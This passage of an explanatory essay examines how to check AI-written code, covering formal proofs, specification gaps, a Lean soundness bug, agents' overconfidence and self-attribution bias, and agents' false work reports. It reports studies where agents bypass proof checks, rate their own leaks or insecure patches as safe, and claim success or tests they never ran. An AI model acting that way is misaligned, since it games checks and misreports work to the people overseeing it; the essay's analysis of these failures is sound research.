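Whatever the other terms add up to, at most one of the two values of *r*ⱼ can make the total zero. Each trial therefore misses a wrong product with probability at most ½. Twenty independent trials reduce this to at most 1 in 1,048,576. For matrices with 1,000 rows, 20 trials take at most 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for recomputing the product.

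Bounds from random tests hold only if the test inputs resemble real use. Freivalds' bound holds for every wrong product, including one designed to deceive, because the checker supplies the randomness, as long as the producer commits to *C* before seeing *r*. But each product needs its own check.

The shop could put a checker like this in front of its payment service. For each refund, a few lines of code would add up the earlier refunds and block any payment that took the total above the original price. This would stop the £130 from going out even with the faulty function still in place. However, whoever wrote those lines would have to know to check the total.

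### Code that comes with a proof

A proof can cover every input, and checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula proposed *proof-carrying code* as a way to safely run programs from untrusted sources. The recipient publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that the program may not access certain memory. The producer sends the program with a proof that it follows the policy. The recipient's computer works out from the program what must be proved, then checks each step of the proof. If someone tampers with the program on the way, either the check fails or the altered program still follows the policy.

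In Necula's scheme the recipient writes the policy, whereas a coding agent may write the code, the proof and the rule that it proves.

Formal verification applies the same idea to what a program is supposed to do. It requires a formal specification, the code, a proof that the code meets the specification, and a checker. In Dafny, a programming language built for this purpose, the programmer writes the conditions that must hold before a function runs and those it must guarantee afterwards. Dafny turns the code and conditions into logical statements and passes them to an automatic solver. Verus does the same for Rust programs. In Lean, a person or an AI system builds the proof more explicitly, and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

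In the refund function, let *P* be the payment, *S* the total already refunded on it, *r* the new request and *g* the amount the program grants. The agent's code sets *g* = *r* if *r* ≤ *P*, and *g* = 0 otherwise.

Suppose the specification requires each refund to be at most the payment (*g* ≤ *P*). If *r* ≤ *P*, then *g* = *r*, so *g* ≤ *P*. If *r* > *P*, then *g* = 0, which is also at most *P*. This proof is valid, and any of the three tools would accept it.

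Now suppose the specification is that the total never exceeds the payment, meaning that if *S* ≤ *P* before the refund, then *S* + *g* ≤ *P* after it. When *r* ≤ *P*, the proof must show that *S* + *r* ≤ *P* given only that *S* and *r* are each at most *P*. This is false when *P* = 100, *S* = 70 and *r* = 60, because *S* + *r* is 130, so no proof exists and a sound checker will reject every attempt.

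The repaired code grants a refund *g*, the smaller of *r* and *P* − *S*. The new total, *S* + *g*, is therefore at most *S* + (*P* − *S*), which is *P*. Since the total starts at zero and no refund takes it above *P*, it stays within the limit after any number of refunds. This short proof covers the trillions of combinations that testers could only sample.

| Specification | Agent's code | Code that refuses every refund | Repaired code |
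|---|---|---|---|
| Each refund is at most the payment | Provable | Provable | Provable |
| The total is at most the payment | Not provable | Provable | Provable |
| The total is at most the payment, and the program grants every request that fits | Not provable | Not provable | Provable |

### How well AI systems write verified code

Proofs about software used to take a huge amount of work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which had 8,700 lines of code in 2009. Proving it correct took 20 person-years, or about half a working day per line of code, and 200,000 lines of proof.

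AI systems can now do some of this work. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof. They call this *vericoding*, in contrast to vibe coding. The models usually had five attempts per task and saw the checker's error messages after each failure. The success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. These rates aren't a fair comparison of the languages, because the tasks differed. Nearly two thirds of the Lean tasks came from a source whose problems can require several functions and a proof that they work together.

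Bursuc and colleagues reported that the share of tasks solved rose from 68% to 96% in a year on an older and easier kind of task, where the code already exists and only the proof is missing. The 96% counts every task that at least one model solved, and the best single model solved 89%.

Success rates are much lower in newer results on a harder task. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports results on VeriContest, which includes programming-contest problems and requires complete verified programs in Rust. On one set of these problems, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 5.51% and Claude Opus 4.7, with a single attempt, on 1.88%. VCG, the researchers' own system, divides the work among seven agents running Opus 4.7 and reached 7.79%. The three had different budgets and chances to repair their work, so the differences between their scores mean little. The low rates also don't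 show that AI systems have got worse since 2025, because the problems are different and the models in Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark received the specification, whereas VCG has to write its own. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

Individual projects have gone much further than these averages suggest. Anthropic announced a complete 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Claude also converted zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean with little human guidance, and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. But companies publish their successes, and zlib has an unusually clear written standard, so a shop's developer can't infer from either project how often an agent would succeed on her code.

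### The argument that proof will become ordinary

The zlib conversion is the main example in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, an essay by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026). He argues that cost has always been the obstacle to proof, and that AI removes it. Programmers would spend their time on specifications and designs, while AI systems wrote the code and the proofs. He expects cryptography, databases and compilers to be rebuilt this way first, because other software depends on them.

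Kleppmann argues that for most software, bugs have cost less than the proofs that would have prevented them, so skipping the proofs was reasonable. If AI makes proofs much cheaper, they will become worthwhile for many programs. He also thinks proof suits language models well, because a nonsensical proof does no harm if the checker rejects it and makes the model try again. With a checked proof, he would accept AI-written code without reading it.

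A mechanical check is a better reason to accept unread code than a good track record, because it doesn't depend on how often the model is right. A model that fails nine times in ten is still useful if the checker reliably identifies the correct attempt. But the check covers only what is in the specification, so proving that code follows the wrong rule doesn't help, however easy such proofs become to produce.

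De Moura goes too far when he writes that the barrier to verified software "is no longer AI capability". The VeriContest results suggest that capability was still a barrier for the models tested, at least when they had to produce everything themselves. De Moura also leads the development of Lean, so he has an interest in the outcome.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

One large body of AI-written mathematics has been only partly machine-checked. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, said the company was publishing Lean versions of many of the proofs and would add more. About 42% of the main results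 had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without one could contain errors, and described the manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished papers.

The warning proved justified within a day, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts. A checker rejects a step with a wrong sign, so an error like this should not survive in a result whose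 whole argument has been translated into Lean.

Most of the 722 manuscripts had hardly been read, so the three withdrawals don't give an error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most to be correct or fixable but some to contain serious errors, and is mainly worried about the results without a Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and thought seven were relevant, of which only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked results first. OpenAI's earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, was closer to what he suggested, because the model formalised every argument in it.

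Even a complete Lean proof can leave readers unsure what it proves. In September, OpenAI released a paper and a Lean proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes how a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof did not match the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but it is not evidence that the paper's argument works. Similarly, if a software company proves one version of a program correct but ships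 another, the proof does not show that the shipped version is correct.

### Whether the specification is right

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because people read the proof, explain it to one another and use it in other work. They thought proofs about programs would never earn that kind of confidence, because they are so long and dull that nobody would read them. They also pointed out that people's requirements are informal while programs are formal, so the step from one to the other can't be a formal proof.

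Machine checking largely resolves the objection that nobody reads the proofs, because Lean can check that each step follows from the last in 13 million lines of proof without anyone reading them. The objection about informal requirements remains, and someone still has to read the statement that the proof establishes.

Some "verified" code has almost no statement of what it should do. Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method for generating Python code by way of Dafny. On one benchmark, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those accepted had no stated guarantee about their results, so Dafny had checked only properties such as whether they would eventually stop. Another 1.9% had a guarantee that referred to a rule in the separate specification. The remaining 3.4% had guarantees that didn't refer to it, though some of those may have been good. The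 earlier method had never asked for such guarantees, so the mistake was to assume that a program was correct because Dafny accepted it.

VCG always ties the proof to a rule in the specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one Rust benchmark, and 14.8% failed on another. The usual explanation would be that the specification didn't capture the request, although a faulty test or tool could produce the same result.

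De Moura replies that trying to prove something exposes wrong assumptions, because the proof gets stuck. That happens if the shop asks for a proof about total refunds. But if the agent writes the rule to be proved, and has already misunderstood it, the proof succeeds and the misunderstanding stays hidden. Kleppmann accepts that an AI system could lose subtleties when translating a request into formal language, but calls this a manageable risk. The fault in the refund example consists entirely of such a loss.

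One of several ways to reduce that risk is to test the specification itself. *Post2Exe*, a method from the VeriContest benchmark, turns the promise about a function's result into a small program and runs it on right and wrong answers. A good specification accepts the right answers and rejects the wrong ones. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only that the result be zero or more. For the list 5, 3, 7, this specification accepts 0, so it is too weak.

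For refunds, the shopkeeper could supply a wrong answer in which the program refunds £70 and then £60 on a £100 payment. The rule about single refunds accepts this answer, which exposes the problem before anyone attempts a proof. Another wrong answer, in which the program refuses a first request for £60, would expose a specification that never requires refunds. Such examples have the same strengths and limits as hidden scenarios.

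De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. For the shop, this might be a program that adds up every refund in the payment records each time, while the fast version keeps a running total. The AI system then proves that the two always give the same answer. As in differential testing, both programs could be based on the same misreading of the requirements, so a person still has to read the slow one.

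Ordinary tests can also make up for a weak specification. The zlib theorem would hold even if the compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged, but Claude's version had also passed zlib's existing tests, which a program that compressed nothing would probably fail. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (Wesselink et al., 2026) likewise combines proof with empirical validation and human supervision.

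### The trusted base

A proof also depends on its trusted base, the parts that must be correct for its conclusion to hold. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three formally verified systems that each run across several computers, and found 16 bugs. Some could crash servers or make them return wrong results. None were in the communication protocols that the developers had proved correct. Most arose where verified code met unverified code, for example because the proof assumed something false about how the surrounding software behaves.

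The Lean version of zlib had the same pattern of faults. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes having Claude attack it with over 105 million generated inputs, after removing the theorems so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified. The attack found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. It also found that a 156-byte file with an enormous stated data size could crash the program. The code that read such files had no proofs. These tests looked for crashes and memory errors rather than wrong output, but they support the view that proof works well on the code it covers.

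The checker can also be wrong. Lean (2026), a set of slides from the project, lists several independently written kernels that can check the same proof, so a disagreement between them reveals a bug in one of them. Multiple versions are more useful here than for voting on answers, because a kernel is small and its task is precisely defined, but the kernels could still share a mistake.

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits found a bug in Lean, outside the kernel. When a program tried to extract one byte of text at an extremely distant position, the result was empty under Lean's logical definition, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Combining the two results "proved" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and anything can be proved from such a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem in a very short proof. This worked only in proofs that use compiled code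 for a step, which means trusting the compiler as well as the kernel. Lean lists this extra assumption if the user checks what a proof depends on. Its developers fixed the bug within five days.

Kleppmann's claim that it is "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past the checker is therefore reasonable for the kernel, but users also have to check the assumptions. This matters more with AI systems, which may try thousands of approaches and keep whatever the checker accepts. Bursuc and colleagues had to screen their models' answers for known ways of bypassing the proof, such as the Lean command that marks a step as unfinished.

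For the repaired refund function, the trusted base includes the record of earlier refunds. The proof assumes that *S* is the true total at the moment the program grants a request. If a customer sends two requests for £60 at the same time and two servers handle them, both may read *S* = 0 and grant the full £60. The shop then pays out £120, even though each server ran the proved code correctly. To prevent this, the shop must make the servers handle refunds on the same payment one at a time, and either extend the proof to cover that or test it separately.

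## How well AI systems predict whether their own work is correct

Most patches come without a proof of correctness, and few developers have time to check every one thoroughly. A developer could ask the agent how likely each patch is to be correct, then check only the doubtful ones. This is safe only if the agent rates the faulty patches as doubtful.

### Calibration and discrimination

If an agent is well calibrated, about 60% of the patches it gives a 60% chance of being correct are correct. An agent discriminates well if it rates correct patches higher than incorrect ones. In this invented example, agents A and B rate the same five patches.

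| Patch | Right? | A's rating | B's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button colour | Yes | 60% | 95% |
| Page layout | Yes | 60% | 95% |
| Email receipt | Yes | 60% | 90% |
| Refund limit | No | 60% | 92% |
| Currency rounding | No | 60% | 80% |

Researchers often measure calibration with the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort the ratings into bands, typically ten percentage points wide, and find the gap in each band between the average rating and the share of patches that were right. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of patches in each band:

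ECE = sum over bands of (patches in band ÷ all patches) × |average rating − share right|.

All of A's ratings fall in one band and average 60%. Three of the five patches are right, which is also 60%, so A's ECE is 0. B gave four ratings of 90% or more, which average 93%, but only three of those four patches (75%) are right, a gap of 0.18. B's other rating is 80% for a wrong patch, a gap of 0.80. B's ECE is 4/5 × 0.18 + 1/5 × 0.80, or about 0.30.

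The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Pairing each right patch in the table with each wrong one gives six pairs. B rates the right patch higher in five of them, so its AUROC is 0.83. A's ratings tie in all six, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing.

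A is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a developer choose which patches to check. If she has time to read only three, she would find both faulty patches by reading the three that B rated lowest. With A she would have to choose at random, and would find both only 30% of the time. But B's ratings are still risky to rely on, because a developer who accepted every patch rated 90% or more would accept the faulty refund patch.

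A confidence score can be well calibrated and still barely distinguish correct work from incorrect work. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, tested a score based on the probability a model assigned to each piece of text it wrote. For one small model on Python tasks, the score's expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.002, but its AUROC was 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

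An agent could be well calibrated about each step of a long task but badly calibrated about the whole task. Suppose it is right 97% of the time at each of 20 steps, and one wrong step ruins the task. It completes 54% of tasks if the errors are independent, but 97% if they all fall in the same 3% of tasks. Lin, Lan and colleagues tested four models in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) and found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all stages of a task also hid overconfidence that appeared late. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey warn in *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* that a series of estimates can look acceptable on standard measures but be badly scaled for deciding when to hand over to a person.

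### Self-knowledge and self-correction

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) traces this research to Kadavath and colleagues, who showed in 2022 that language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. Predicting whether it can recall a fact is simpler for a model than predicting whether a long series of edits and commands will fix a bug. Huang and colleagues later found that models struggle to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and often do worse after trying.

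Both results predate today's reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer and can correct mistakes along the way. It is harder to get a prediction from such a model before it attempts a problem, because it may solve the problem while estimating its chance of success. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, therefore switched reasoning off when they asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. Only the Claude models showed a trend towards making this distinction better.

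Coding agents can also run their code, which gives them some of the outside feedback that Huang's experiments withheld, but they still miss many of their own faults. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 real software changes that had passed review but contained a defect, typically fixed about three months later. In one, a contributor to the testing tool Pytest changed how it recognises a certain kind of folder. The new method did not work for users of the popular package manager conda, so Pytest began running test files from other people's packages.

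Eleven models received the original requests without being told about the defects. On average they completed 60.7% of the tasks, but only 14.8% while also avoiding the defect. When they were told about the defect, they succeeded 91.2% of the time, so they could usually fix it but did not recognise it. Asking Claude Opus 5 to look for such defects raised the share of tasks it completed while avoiding the defect by 11 percentage points, but such prompts often made models worse at the original task. Popular sets of code-review instructions didn't help.

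The 14.8% figure overstates how often agents leave defects in ordinary work, because Patel and colleagues included only changes in which human authors and reviewers had missed something. The gap between 14.8% and 91.2% is more useful because the defects were the same in both conditions.

### How confident agents are in their patches

Kaddour and colleagues had three models attempt 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks require changes to about four files on average. Another copy of each model gave an explicit probability of success, either before the attempt or after seeing the patch. This copy could read the project's files and history but not run any code. In a third condition, the researchers told it to look for bugs in the patch before giving an estimate.

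| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that were right | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after seeing the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after seeing the patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| ECE before the attempt | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| ECE after seeing the patch | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
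| ECE after looking for bugs | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

All three models greatly overestimated their success, and their ratings of finished patches were little better than guessing at distinguishing correct patches from incorrect ones. Gemini's estimates before the attempt averaged 99%, so they could hardly differ from one task to another.

The model's estimates separated successes from failures slightly better before the attempt than after it, even though the model had less information beforehand. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. For example, one task involved a dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before the attempt, the model estimated a 45% chance of success, with a note that the agent would have to know the exact name of an internal setting. Its estimate rose to 82% after it was shown a tidy patch, but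 the patch failed.

With 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes per model, these differences in discrimination could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for GPT's AUROC was 0.50 to 0.75 before the attempt and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. The overestimates are much too large to be due to chance.

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates partway through the work. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and GPT's fell from 67% to 47%. Confidence fell by about as much on the tasks that succeeded as on those that failed, so the drop was not a useful warning of failure.

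### Looking for bugs, and rescaling the estimates

Telling the model to look for bugs improved calibration in all three cases, at about twice the cost per patch. One failed patch added a single line that was supposed to make a book catalogue return a new identifier. The model gave it an 85% chance of being correct in an ordinary review, but only 25% when told to look for bugs, because it then found that another function would still leave the identifier out of the results.

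That review found a real problem, but a lower expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't always mean that a model has become better at telling correct patches from wrong ones. When most patches are wrong and most ratings are high, lowering every rating by the same amount brings the average rating closer to the share of patches that are correct. This seems to be what happened with GPT, whose ratings fell by 11 points on correct patches and 12 on wrong ones. Claude's fell by 8 and 16 points, and Gemini's by 5 and 18, so these two models may have become better at spotting wrong patches, though neither difference was statistically significant.

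Kaddour and colleagues obtained a far better ECE for GPT, 0.01, by rescaling its ordinary ratings without another review. They used *Platt scaling*, which converts each rating *s* to

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*)),

choosing *a* and *b* to match the actual results. If *a* is positive, a higher rating before the conversion is still higher after it. The order of the patches doesn't change, so AUROC stays at 0.58. And because GPT's ratings said so little about which patches were right, the best fit moves nearly all of them close to the overall success rate of 35%. A rating of 60% might become 33%, for example, and a rating of 90% might become 37%. The result resembles agent A in the invented table, with accurate ratings that can't tell the developer which patches to read.

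The 0.01 may also be optimistic, because Kaddour and colleagues don't mention testing the conversion on tasks they hadn't used to fit it. Even a properly tested conversion would be wrong for a project where the agent succeeds much more or less often than it did on those tasks. A developer would have to fit her own conversion, using patches that somebody had checked.

### Accepting every patch rated above 70%

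Suppose a company accepts every patch that the model rates at 70% or more and sends the rest to a person. In the experiment, 84 of the 300 patches were right and 216 were wrong. Under ordinary review, 72% of the wrong patches got a rating of at least 70%, so the company would accept about 156 of them. Kaddour and colleagues don't report what share of the right patches were rated that high. Even if all 84 were, they would make up only 35% of the roughly 240 accepted patches.

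The bug-hunting review gave high ratings to 45% of the wrong patches, or about 97. If every patch with a high rating were accepted, at most 46% of the accepted patches would be right.

These results are so bad partly because the tasks were hard. If 90 of an agent's 100 patches were right and it still rated 72% of the wrong ones at least 70% likely to be right, the company would accept about 7 wrong patches and at most 90 right ones. At least 7% of accepted patches would then be wrong, compared with 10% if the company accepted everything. A rating of at least 70% multiplies the odds that a patch is right by at most 1 ÷ 0.72, or about 1.4, so it is weak evidence that the patch is right.

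### Newer models

The models in this experiment are out of date. The closest test of newer models is in *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a preliminary study mainly about how well agents keep track of time. Agents had to rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code, then score their own work from 0 to 100. The researchers compared these scores with the results of hidden tests.

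Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored themselves about 20 points too high on average, and their scores were only weakly related to how well they did on each task. GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overestimated its scores, and on several runs it gave itself a score in the mid-90s when the true score was below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually scored itself too low, typically by more than 10 points.

However, Opus 5 may not be a better judge of its work. Its average result was 96.8%, so it had little room to overestimate. When it and Sol attempted PHP, a large and difficult program, both gave themselves scores of around 70, but the true scores were 7 and 14.5. This resembles the behavior of a model that gives itself much the same score however good its work is, and so underrates its good work and overrates its bad work. The study doesn't report AUROC, so its results can't show whether Opus 5 is the better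 judge. The models were also asked to rate how good their work was, rather than how likely it was to be entirely right.

*Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) found a similar problem in agents that build forecasting models. The agents submitted models of investment returns and stated the probability that each would beat a simple benchmark in a later period. The table covers cases where the agent concluded it had found something useful.

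| Agent | Average stated probability | Submitted model beat the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 59% | 41% |
| Sol | 69% | 48% |
| Terra | 66% | 35% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 8% |

The agent's stated probability added almost nothing to its yes-or-no conclusion as a predictor of which models would succeed. Chance plays a larger part in forecasting returns than in fixing a bug, so the agent's difficulty telling which models would succeed is less surprising here. But a well-calibrated agent would have stated lower probabilities to account for chance.

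### When a model rates work as its own

In Kaddour's experiment, the copy that rated the patch had not written it. Coding agents often judge their work in the same conversation where they did it, which makes their ratings worse. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on coding and computer-use tasks and compared how a model rated a piece of work in three situations. In the baseline, a user presented the work in a new conversation. In the other two, the model had either written the work earlier in the conversation or wrote and rated it in a single reply.

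When models rated the correctness of patches for SWE-bench problems, AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 when the patch was in an earlier reply, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in one reply. Ratings rose more for wrong patches than for right ones, so they separated the two less well, whereas a uniform rise would have harmed only calibration.

Khullar and colleagues also planted comments in code that led models to write insecure patches. In one setting, a model was five times more likely to approve such a patch when the patch appeared as its own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 in the conversation where it had leaked them. Differences in the other direction, with the higher rating in the original conversation, were five to ten times less common.

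Telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect on its ratings, which typically stayed within half a point of one another whoever the prompt named as the author. The bias in models' ratings of their own work depended on whether the work appeared in the conversation as the model's own reply and whether that model had actually produced it. When a model rated another model's patch, presented as its own earlier reply, AUROC stayed at 0.99. A company that tests its reviewing system on a fixed set of patches from other sources would therefore miss the bias. Giving models more room to reason did not consistently reduce it.

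The baseline of 0.99 is much higher than the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found, but the tasks were different. Khullar and colleagues gave the models the relevant files and had them write each patch in one go, without running anything. They also chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve. The wrong patches may have been much easier to spot than those left by an agent that had already fixed its obvious mistakes. The drop from 0.99 is good evidence of the bias, but 0.99 is not a realistic estimate of how well a fresh copy of a model can review an agent's finished work.

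Self-attribution bias is a change in a model's rating of the same text when the text's place in the conversation changes. It differs from *self-preference*, a tendency to favour text in one's own style. Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that GPT-4 could recognise its own writing and linked this ability to a preference for it. Other research suggests that models favour text they find predictable, which includes their own. Moving the text to a new conversation should remove self-attribution bias, but self-preference can remain because the style of the text doesn't change.

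A model can be overconfident without either bias. The raters in Kaddour's experiment worked in separate conversations and still rated the patches too highly. In a small additional test with 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own, by 19 points. These differences may partly reflect sound judgement, since GPT's patches were correct more often in the main experiment. Both models rated both sets of patches too highly, so a preference for their own work can't be the main cause of their overconfidence.

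An agent writes its work report at the end of the conversation in which it wrote the code, and Khullar and colleagues found ratings least reliable in that setting. Asking a fresh copy of the model to rate the patch is an easy improvement, though it won't correct general overconfidence.

### Ways to improve self-assessment

*Training on calibration* rewards a model for accurate probabilities as well as for good work. One suitable reward is

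1 − (*c* − *Y*)²,

where *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance of success is *p*, the average reward is 1 − *p*(1 − *c*)² − (1 − *p*)*c*². Its slope with respect to *c* is 2(*p* − *c*), so the reward is highest when *c* = *p*. A model can't gain by exaggerating or by false modesty.

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) used this reward to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on text-based games and simulated online shopping. During training on recorded attempts, AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68 in one game, from 0.58 to 0.72 in another, and from 0.46 to 0.85 in the shopping task. When the model played the first game live, training reduced its ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing its success rate.

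Part of the improvement in AUROC came from an easy cue, the length of the attempt, because long attempts tend to fail. A formula using only the number of steps and the length of the output reached 0.79 to 0.86. After Hathidara removed the influence of these two factors, the trained model's AUROC was still 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, compared with 0.48 to 0.53 before training. In live play, the model mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. That would help a developer decide which patches to read, but not which of five attempts at one bug to keep. The gains may not be as large for a leading model writing software.

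*Reading the model's internal states* is a way to predict success without asking the model. Mammen and colleagues trained a simple program, called a probe, to make this prediction from the numbers inside a model as it chose its actions. On Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the probe's AUROC was 0.81 for shell commands (compared with 0.63 for the score based on text probabilities), 0.84 for database queries (compared with 0.62) and 0.71 for Python (compared with 0.56). The models were small and the tasks lasted at most ten turns. A developer who uses a commercial model normally can't see its internal states, so the company that runs the model would have to provide the score.

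Tools help with faults that produce an error message. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) gave an agent 20 business tasks, such as filling orders within a budget, in software that companies use to manage stock and sales. When told to buy only from American suppliers, the agent wrote code that searched suppliers' names for words such as "American" or "Northern", although the database recorded each supplier's country. The code ran without errors. Across the tasks, the agent almost always reported success, whether or not it had followed the rules. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that agents treat a task as complete once the code runs, because running code gives them plenty of feedback about coding mistakes and hardly any about mistakes in the business decision. The study is small, used models from 2025 and was done by a company that works on agents, but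 its explanation also fits the fact that agents' tests of their own code are weak evidence that the code is correct.

*Sampling several answers* measures confidence by how much the answers agree. It can expose a lucky guess, because other attempts will probably differ. It fails when the attempts share a mistake, as they often did in Mehta's study. Agreement between different models can also mislead. In 87% of cases, the three models in Kaddour's study agreed before any attempt on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Combining two estimates from the same model gave modest gains. Taking the lower of GPT's estimates from before and after the attempt reduced its ECE from 0.42 to 0.32. Taking the higher one raised its AUROC from 0.58 to 0.68 but made its calibration slightly worse.

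### What introspection can reveal

Lindsey (2026), cited by Kaddour and colleagues, found evidence that language models have a limited ability to introspect, meaning to report accurately on their own internal states. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found evidence that models also contain information about their likely success. Probes could predict a model's success on maths and coding problems from its internal state before it had produced any output.

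A probe's success doesn't show that the model can put the same information into words. Before Hathidara trained the small Qwen model, a measure of its uncertainty about each next piece of text predicted success better than its stated confidence did in all three settings, so the stated confidence left out useful information. After training, stated confidence was the better predictor, so a model can learn to give better estimates. Better estimates don't prove introspection, though, because the model may be learning which kinds of task usually go wrong, and an outside observer could learn that from the same records.

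Even a model with perfect introspection could report only the doubts it had. If the shop's agent had been unsure whether to limit each refund or the total, an accurate report of that doubt would have been very useful. But if it considered only a limit on each refund, it would have accurately reported high confidence, and the shop would still have paid out £130.

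## Whether AI agents report truthfully what they did

In a work report, an agent may estimate the probability that its code works, which is a guess because nobody has fully checked the code. The agent also describes what it did, including which files it read, which tests it ran and where it put the code. This should be the easiest part to get right, because the agent has just done the work and the harness has logged every step. Several studies from 2026 compared agents' reports with their logs or with the results of their work, and found that the reports were often wrong.

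### Mistakes, overclaims and lies

A false or doubtful statement in a report can be one of several things, and each needs different evidence to establish it.

| Kind of statement | Example from the refund task | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken forecast | "Customers won't be able to get back more than they paid", a week before the shop refunds £130 | Later events |
| Hallucination | "The payment library blocks repeated refunds", when it has no such feature | The library's code or documentation |
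| Unsupported claim | "Refunds work in every currency", when the agent tried only pounds | The lack of anything in the log that confirms it |
| Overclaim | "I tested repeated refunds", when the log shows one test of one refund | The log |
| Lie | "I tested repeated refunds", from an agent that knows it didn't and wants the shop to believe it did | Evidence of what the agent knew and intended |

An investigator can show that an agent overclaimed without showing that it lied. If the agent says it tested a second refund, but the log, which records every tool call, contains no such test, the agent didn't run one. Calling the same claim a lie would require knowing what was going on inside the model, since the agent may instead have been confused or lost track. The claim would be false even if the agent delivered a correct patch.

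### OverclaimBench

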